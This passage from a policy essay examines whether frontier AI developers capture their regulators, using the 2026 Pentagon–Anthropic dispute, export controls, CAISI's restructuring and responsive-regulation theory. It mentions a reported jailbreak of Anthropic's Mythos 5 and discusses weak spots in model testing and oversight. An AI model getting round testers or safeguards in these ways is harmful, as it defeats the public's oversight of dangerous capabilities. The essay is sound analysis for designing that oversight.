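Records from Hochul's office could settle more of this. If a lobbyist's draft contained the wording that she later sent to the legislature, the industry's part would be close to proved. If her staff had decided to copy SB 53 before they met any companies, that part would look much smaller. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, has already used this method in Europe. Birhane and colleagues quote its conclusion, based on documents it obtained, that technology companies had "reduced safety obligations" in EU rules on AI through years of pressure. The group is a committed critic of the industry, but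 others can check its documents.

Even if the industry caused the change in New York, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the state's law still gives large developers duties they would not otherwise have there. It would also be corrosive capture, the kind most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared. The change gives Sacks's theory little support, because the amended Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers and leaves their smaller rivals largely alone.

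## Are the companies capturing the state, or the state the companies?

Companies influence the state through lobbying and campaign donations, but in 2026 the federal government also showed how much power it had over them. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two strongest models, and the White House got OpenAI to stagger the release of its own.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

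American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits were purely contractual, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or stop it from breaking the terms. The Pentagon did not at first treat the terms as a security problem, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

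In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

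The Pentagon objected to a company setting any limits on the military. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, WFMD reports. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, later gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception, which would be hard to rely on in combat. Thayer (2026) makes the general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

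Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. This argument was weaker, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot properly evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). But this objection applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

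Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 4 March, the day after the designation was formally signed, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

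### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin found Anthropic did not fit the definition. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

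The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the ban, weighing possible financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority did not think manipulation required a bad motive, so a judge should consider Anthropic's conduct rather than its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had covert sabotage in mind. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a security risk simply by being willing and able to enforce a licence term that the Pentagon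 considers unreasonable.

CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it has an interest in alarming other contractors. But Henderson's point is strong, because software companies commonly restrict how customers use their products.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling covers the much broader ban on doing business with the company.

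### Two models held back in June, and a third

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

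The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. Officials cited national security, and RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, says the order reportedly came after Amazon reported a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5. The White House worried that China could exploit it. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic said that the letter did not explain the concern and that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review.

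By then, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, the first time officials had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to look for threats.

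OpenAI complied but said it would have preferred a different kind of release, and that the government was acting before it had finished writing its standards. After more testing and talks between officials and its executives, OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. A White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", because the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That was legally correct, but OpenAI had still waited two weeks. A request also gives a company less to challenge in court than an order does.

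### The testing unit moves closer to the White House

The American testing unit, CAISI, had little influence on these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that the results barely affected the decision. The decision came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, Wiles and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

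In October the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the unit. In November ABC News reported that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

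On one reading, this is political control. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who stopped the unit from publishing its evaluations, and the White House had already removed Burns as director. Officials who work beside the president's advisers may find it harder to tell them that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that an unpopular company's model is safe.

Another interpretation is that the unit will finally have some influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. The events of June support this interpretation, since testing doesn't protect anyone if the results aren't used.

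UK AISI shows that a testing body can have influence and still speak publicly. The American move is more worrying because outsiders could not tell whether the White House had changed an unpublished result. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the unit a basis in law, making it harder for any administration to control or abolish it.

### Capture, politicisation or mutual dependence?

If industry has captured the state, we would expect officials to act against developers rarely, and only when other companies want them to. We would also expect developers to usually get what they ask for.

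Under politicisation, we would expect companies that behave alike to fare differently depending on their standing with officeholders, and control of the tests to move towards the president.

When a government and a company depend on each other, each can hurt the other, so both are likely to make threats but stop short of a complete break. Suppose a department wants a contract term worth $100m to it. If switching to a rival's model would cost $50m, the supplier has to take a threat to leave seriously. If no rival can do the job and losing the model would cost $500m, the supplier can ignore the threat. Officials are therefore likely to be toughest on companies they can replace, and to back down when they need the product.

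| Event | Capture by industry | Politicisation | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | Against | Strongly for | Weakly for |
| Officials keep negotiating with Anthropic and adopt Mythos | Unclear | Against | Strongly for |
| Commerce cuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Against | Weakly for | Against |
| Commerce lifts the restrictions after 18 days | Weakly for | Against | For |
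| The White House delays GPT-5.6 | Against | Against | Weakly for |
| The testing unit moves towards the White House | Unclear | For | Unclear |

The blacklisting is the best evidence of politicisation because Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and attitude in their statements about it. A customer who was only unhappy with the terms could have gone elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the same day, with a "safety layer" that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If the safeguards were real, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to what it had punished Anthropic for wanting. The difference in treatment looks less political if Amodei was right, because OpenAI had then just agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

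Rivals took over much of Anthropic's classified work, but there is no sign that they asked for the ban. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, as did trade associations and former military leaders. The court's docket lists only one brief supporting the Pentagon, from Thayer.

The government also needed Anthropic while punishing it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened the company. In April, senior White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. This fits mutual dependence, since Claude had substitutes but Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws.

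The June order fits that explanation badly because it hit the models that were hardest to replace. Amazon had a part in the order, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that it took its concerns to Bessent. This might suggest that one company was using the state against a competitor, but Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, and a responsible company should report a serious flaw.

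Fear of hackers may explain both June decisions better than any of the three theories. OpenAI was in much better standing with the administration than Anthropic, but it also had to hold back a model for about as long. Its treatment was gentler, since it received a request and could keep serving approved customers. But GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, whereas people were already using Anthropic's models.

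Politicisation therefore explains the Pentagon's action best, and mutual dependence explains why officials so often relented. Capture by industry explains the events least well, but the comparison is biased against it because quiet favours, unlike public clashes, do not make news. If a tester softened a finding for a company in good standing, outsiders would not know to count it. An administration could also go easy on the industry as a whole while punishing individual companies that defy it.

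### Can favouring obedient companies become capture?

The size of the penalty affects whether other developers will speak out. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200m over two years, but the company feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. Suppose another developer sees a 5% chance that public criticism would bring the same treatment. Speaking out would have an expected cost of $10m if only a $200m contract were at risk, but $100m if $2bn in sales were at risk, and its directors might well tell the chief executive to keep quiet.

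This kind of silence serves officeholders, so at first it is politicisation. It could become capture in two ways. A company might trade its silence for lighter oversight, which would meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry act to bring about the shift. Officials might also come to hear only from companies that agree with them. Because the state relies on developers for much of what it knows about frontier models, driving away critics would leave it with information from the companies that gain most by reassuring it. Neither route requires the whole industry to benefit. A regulator that was strict with Anthropic but lenient with three of its rivals would still be failing the public in its oversight of those three.

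There is some evidence of a chilling effect. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar punishment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

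But the critics still speak publicly, and the government has not excluded them. Anthropic commented on a draft of the White House's framework for reviewing models and signed the accord in September. The leaders of OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic's call for a slowdown that month. However, calling for slower development is safer than criticising the military, which is what led to the blacklisting.

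The clearest change so far is in the Pentagon's contracts. Hegseth's January order requires its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their products. Whether that harms the public depends on whether one trusts elected officials and existing law more than a company's own limits. The requirement alone isn't capture, because the military wanted it and the companies gave something up. It would become evidence of capture if the suppliers that accepted it then received easier safety reviews, which the government keeps secret.

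## Can closeness make oversight better?

A regulator who works with a firm learns things that a hostile one often does not. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), the best-known defence of close regulation, rests partly on this point. Braithwaite had spent years watching inspectors at work. In coal mines, a company's own safety director would sometimes take the inspector aside and explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, but would pay if the inspector insisted. Inspectors who behaved like police got little of this help. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that friendly regulators were easy to capture, and they looked for a way to keep the benefits of closeness without that risk.

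### Persuasion first, with sanctions in reserve

An agency that punishes first spends its time in court instead of inspecting mines. It also insults managers who would have obeyed anyway and teaches the rest to hunt for loopholes, which the agency then has to close with more rules. But an agency that relies on persuasion alone lets firms that care only about money take advantage of it. Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the dishonest 5% faced a credible threat.

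Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend starting with persuasion and escalating only when it fails. They draw this as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most used method, at the base. Above it come warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary closure and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The intermediate penalties matter as much as the final one, because a regulator whose only penalty is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know this. Firms can also gain by dragging out negotiations unless the penalties rise in the meantime.

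Having severe sanctions can let an agency be gentle. A survey of 96 Australian regulators found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The survey could not show whether these agencies got better results than the others. Some regulators with weak sanctions have to bluff. British water-pollution inspectors hinted that prosecution would have severe consequences when the actual fines were tiny, which works only until a firm with good lawyers tests the threat.

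### When does cooperation pay?

The political scientist John Scholz modelled cooperation between regulators and firms as a game, using the example of a factory that emits sulphur. A cooperative factory invests in a cheap new way of cutting pollution, and a flexible regulator overlooks minor breaches in return. A strict regulator enforces every rule, including the requirement to install an expensive device called a scrubber.

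| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Factory cooperates | 100 tons removed, factory pays $2m | 125 tons removed, factory pays $4m |
| Factory evades | 50 tons removed, factory pays $1m | 75 tons removed, factory pays $3m |

If the regulator and the factory deal with each other only once, strictness removes 25 more tons whatever the factory does, and evasion saves the factory $1m whatever the regulator does. So the regulator is strict and the factory evades, and they remove 75 tons for $3m when they could have removed 100 tons for $2m.

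Repeated dealings can change this. A regulator who plays tit for tat starts out flexible, turns strict in the round after the factory evades, and relaxes once the factory cooperates again. Evading once saves the factory $1m, but in the next round it cooperates while the regulator is still strict, and pays $4m instead of $2m. Evasion therefore pays only if the chance of a next round is below one-half. The same threshold applies to the regulator, who would gain 25 tons by going back on the deal and lose 50 tons when the factory retaliated.

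This works because evasion is only modestly profitable. If evading earned the factory $10m instead of costing it $1m, evading once would gain it $12m, and tit for tat would take back only $2m. The factory would not cooperate even if it were certain to meet the regulator again. The regulator would need a penalty that grew with the gain from evading, which the upper part of the pyramid is meant to provide.

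Frontier AI developers release new models every few months or faster, so they and the government's testers expect to meet again, which favours cooperation. But a developer that believes its next model will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds of testing.

### Why do the same conditions breed capture?

In the Australian survey, agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few firms, when those firms were all in one industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting them and when many inspectors came from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite say they cannot tell from this whether cooperation or capture was at work, because both depend on repeated dealings. A firm and a corrupt official also need time to learn whether they can trust each other. The testing of frontier models matches the conditions under which agencies prosecuted less almost exactly.

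The usual precautions against capture are rotating staff and limiting their discretion. Ayres and Braithwaite reject both because they destroy cooperation along with capture. An inspector who will never return cannot reward or punish a firm later, and one bound by a rulebook cannot accept a cheaper solution. If the rulebook raised the factory's cost of cooperating from $2m to $2.4m, evading once would save $1.4m and cost $1.6m in the next round, so the factory would cooperate only if the chance of meeting again was at least 88%.

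Their argument is stronger against rulebooks than against rotating inspectors, because a new inspector can read the file and continue the last one's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American reactor sites and moves them after at most seven years, which is long enough to know a plant well.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that some capture is good. By capture they mean that the regulator gives some weight to the firm's interests. In inefficient capture, a cooperating firm starts to cheat because the regulator no longer retaliates, and everyone but the firm loses. In zero-sum capture, the two sides were already fighting, and the regulator gives up and lets the firm cheat. Despite the name, the public may lose more than the firm gains. In efficient capture, the two sides stop fighting and cooperate, because a regulator who counts the firm's costs no longer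 makes demands that cost far more than they achieve.

A tester of AI models may be captured in this good sense if they let a developer release a model on time with a dangerous ability switched off, but a tester who leaves that ability out of the report is captured in a bad sense.

The good and bad effects of closeness can arrive together. In the factory example, suppose avoiding 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1m to the public. Turning strict then gains the public $1m and costs the factory $2m, whether the factory is cooperating or cheating. Once the regulator gives the factory's money one-third of the weight and the public's two-thirds, it no longer has a reason to turn strict in either case. It therefore stops making unreasonable demands of cooperating factories, but it also stops punishing cheats.

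Ayres and Braithwaite accept that nothing in the game guarantees the right mixture. They rely on professional culture, in which colleagues would look down on inspectors who hound cooperative firms or let cheats go. That is a lot to ask of culture, because by Kwak's account firms influence it.

### Adding a third party

Their main remedy is tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the relationship. The group has the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and to sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator. In workplace safety, the simplest case, an elected union representative walks round with the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can take the employer to court if the inspector will not. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the early 1990s.

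A third party can reduce what a firm gains from capture. In the factory game, a captured regulator lets the factory evade for $1m, but a group with the power to prosecute can push the cost back up to $3m, so the factory has to win over the group too. If evading safely saves $1m and winning over each overseer costs $0.4m, it is worth capturing a regulator who works alone. Capturing the regulator and two groups would cost $1.2m, more than the factory would save. Some activists cannot be won over at any price. The group also helps an inspector who wants to stay on good terms with the firm, because the inspector can truthfully say that the group will act if the agency does not.

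The group's leaders could also be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite want the position to be contestable, rather than overseen by another layer of guardians. Members who see the same information can then vote their leaders out, and rival groups can take the seat. Most members need not pay attention most of the time, as long as a few read the reports and object.

Firms tend to worry more about zealots. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups creates much of their zealotry. A group that officials keep uninformed cannot tell whether the factory is cooperating, and it will always demand strictness because strictness removes 25 more tons either way. A group that knows the facts and takes part in negotiations has a reason to compromise, because it could lose future deals.

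The little evidence available on this was mixed. Scholz compared 34 American states and found that firm but forgiving enforcement of workplace safety worked better. He also found that enforcement worked worse where workers were more involved, but he measured involvement by how often workers complained, and workers probably complain more where enforcement is poor.

Other research suggested that third parties are more often weak than zealous. Joseph Rees studied an American programme in which committees of managers and workers policed safety on building sites. The committees dealt with most hazards in minutes, often without consulting the rules. When a serious dispute arose, the manager sometimes simply decided the answer and announced it.

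Braithwaite wrote in a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". That is too strong, because the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators worked without a third party and still kept reactors out of cities against the utilities' wishes.

### How well has cooperative regulation worked?

The broadest review, *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), covers 30 articles that measured results in 24 cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on how individual officials applied it and how firms experienced it. Tripartism, the boldest of the proposals, is also one of the least tested, with only two cases compared with nineteen for tit for tat.

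The review also describes a case that reverses the pyramid. Local officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu enforced a new energy-efficiency rule harshly at first, which made clear that they were serious about it. They relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Starting harshly may suit a new industry better than starting with persuasion, because nobody yet knows what the rules require or which firms to trust.

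Researchers have tested this question mainly in nursing homes. After a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes and compared their answers with the homes' compliance records. Homes showed some sign of complying better when their managers expected the government to notice breaches. Managers' views of how likely or severe a punishment would be made no difference.

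This fits poorly with the game, in which fear of the next round makes firms comply, and better with the view that most managers obey for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about a full pyramid of sanctions, because the federal government's only sanctions were three ways of withholding money.

In another Australian study, Braithwaite and Makkai found that homes improved after inspections in which managers felt the inspectors trusted them. This trust may have motivated the managers to do better, but inspectors may also have been quicker to trust homes that were about to improve anyway.

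American results give more support to punishment. *A Study of Regulatory Compliance in U.S. Nursing Homes* (Schumacher, 2025) found that financial penalties deterred later violations, while other enforcement actions had limited effect. Very large fines could endanger a home's finances, which is a reason to have moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid as well as severe ones at the top. The two countries' results may conflict less than they appear to, since a manager's guess about possible sanctions differs from the experience of paying one.

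Aviation depends even more on trust. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but does not learn who sent a report, and it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The FAA tried to run such a system itself in 1975, but pilots did not trust their regulator with such reports.

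Reports to NASA have revealed many hazards that inspectors would not have seen. They cannot show how much safer they have made flying, because people choose whether to report, and a rise in reports may mean more danger or more candour. Many airlines also have their own reporting programmes, in which a committee with one member each from the FAA, the airline and usually the union decides what to do about each report. This is close to tripartism, except that no member represents the public.

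The FAA's dealings with Southwest Airlines show how such trust can go wrong. In March 2007 Southwest voluntarily disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for days, and several turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had become too collaborative with the airline and recommended rotating supervisors, one of the remedies Ayres and Braithwaite reject.

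The American nuclear industry began inspecting itself after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to examine each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Rees, who had studied the building sites, gained unusual access to the institute for his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. He credited the institute with much of the industry's improvement in the 1980s, when emergency shutdowns became far rarer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its requirements in those years, and no plants went without peer inspection, so nobody can separate the two effects.

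Rees also found that peer pressure had limits. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania brushed off the institute's criticism for years. That changed after the regulator learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

The institute keeps its reports confidential but shares some with the regulator. An advocacy group asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the regulator could withhold them, because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The close relationship gave the regulator more information without making it available to the advocacy group.

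### Is there a pyramid for frontier AI?

The United States has the base of a pyramid and the tip, with little in between.

| Level | What officials can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Test models by agreement and give private advice |
| Warning | Tell companies informally that late reports or poor repairs are unacceptable |
| Fine | In New York from 2027, up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
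| Suspension | Use export controls, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Exclusion | Ban a developer from military supply chains, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic |

A developer with revenue of $20bn a year earns $1m in about 26 minutes, so the fines are far too small to outweigh the profit from an early release. The next penalty up is far harsher, as the June shutdown showed.

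The power to punish also lies with the wrong officials. The testing unit, CAISI, cannot fine a developer or delay a release. If a developer stops cooperating, the testers can retaliate only by refusing to test, which would hurt them more than the developer. Cox blamed the failure of the SEC's supervision of investment banks on the same kind of voluntary arrangement. The officials who can punish developers have done so over a contract dispute as well as safety. Tit for tat depends on firms knowing that officials will leave them alone if they behave, and the blacklisting of Anthropic put that in doubt.

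Countries without large AI developers of their own have less to threaten foreign developers with. Braithwaite describes a variant for poor countries that are too weak to escalate against powerful corporations alone, in which regulators build up pressure by bringing in more and more partners. Britain is rich, but it is in a similar position with American developers. It could ask other governments to join it in refusing to buy models that British testers have not seen.

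Enforced self-regulation, another idea in the book, might provide part of the missing middle. Under this model, each company writes its own safety rules, an agency approves them or sends them back, and the state punishes the company for breaking them. California's SB 53 does part of this. The state can fine large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, but no agency has to approve a framework first.

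Ayres and Braithwaite would also make the company's compliance director criminally liable for failing to tell the regulator when managers overruled a safety recommendation. The White House Accord has nothing like this. A duty to report overruled findings to CAISSI would add little work, because it would require no new tests.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Insiders at drug companies can see things that government inspectors would struggle to find. At one Australian subsidiary, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. In another case, a medical director suspected that a scientist who should have run 100 trials had run ten and invented the rest. The director could quietly check how many animals and how much of the drug the scientist had used, which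 a government inspector could hardly have done without arousing suspicion.

An evaluator inside an AI developer could check in a similar way whether the company had used as much computing power on a safety test as it claimed. Anthropic cut short METR's attempt at a related check, and Amodei's proposed law on embedded evaluators could remove a company's power to cut such checks short.

Embedding alone would not produce tripartism. An evaluator like METR has some of the information a regulator has, and sometimes more, but it has no vote on whether a model is safe to release and no right to sue. Government inspectors modeled on those at nuclear plants would have legal authority, and limiting their time at one company would reduce the risk of capture. CAISI would need many more staff to post even two or three people at each of the main developers.

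A group with all three rights would still face two obstacles, secrecy and the law on who may sue. A panel of outside lawyers with security clearances could partly solve the secrecy problem by arguing for the public when officials and a developer disagree about a classified test. Since 2015, the US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on such lawyers to argue for privacy in secret cases. But the court decides when to call on them, and they cannot start a case. The government also decides who gets a clearance, so an administration could keep its critics off the panel. And members of a public group could hardly vote out a representative whose work they were not allowed to see, so the position would not be contestable in the way Ayres and Braithwaite require.

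Suing is possible in principle. Under the Clean Water Act, citizens can take a polluter to court if the government has not acted within 60 days of being notified. But in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot let people sue over a breach of the law unless they have suffered a concrete injury or face one soon. Someone who fishes in a polluted river can show such an injury, but a group worried that an untested model might one day help start an epidemic probably cannot.

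Employees may be the most practical third party. The Australian state of Victoria had about 14,000 elected workplace safety representatives and 200 government inspectors, and the representatives were on site every day. Staff at an AI developer understand the models, and some already hold security clearances. But a miner who reports a weak roof is protecting his own life, while many engineers at a frontier developer own shares that could lose value if a release is late.
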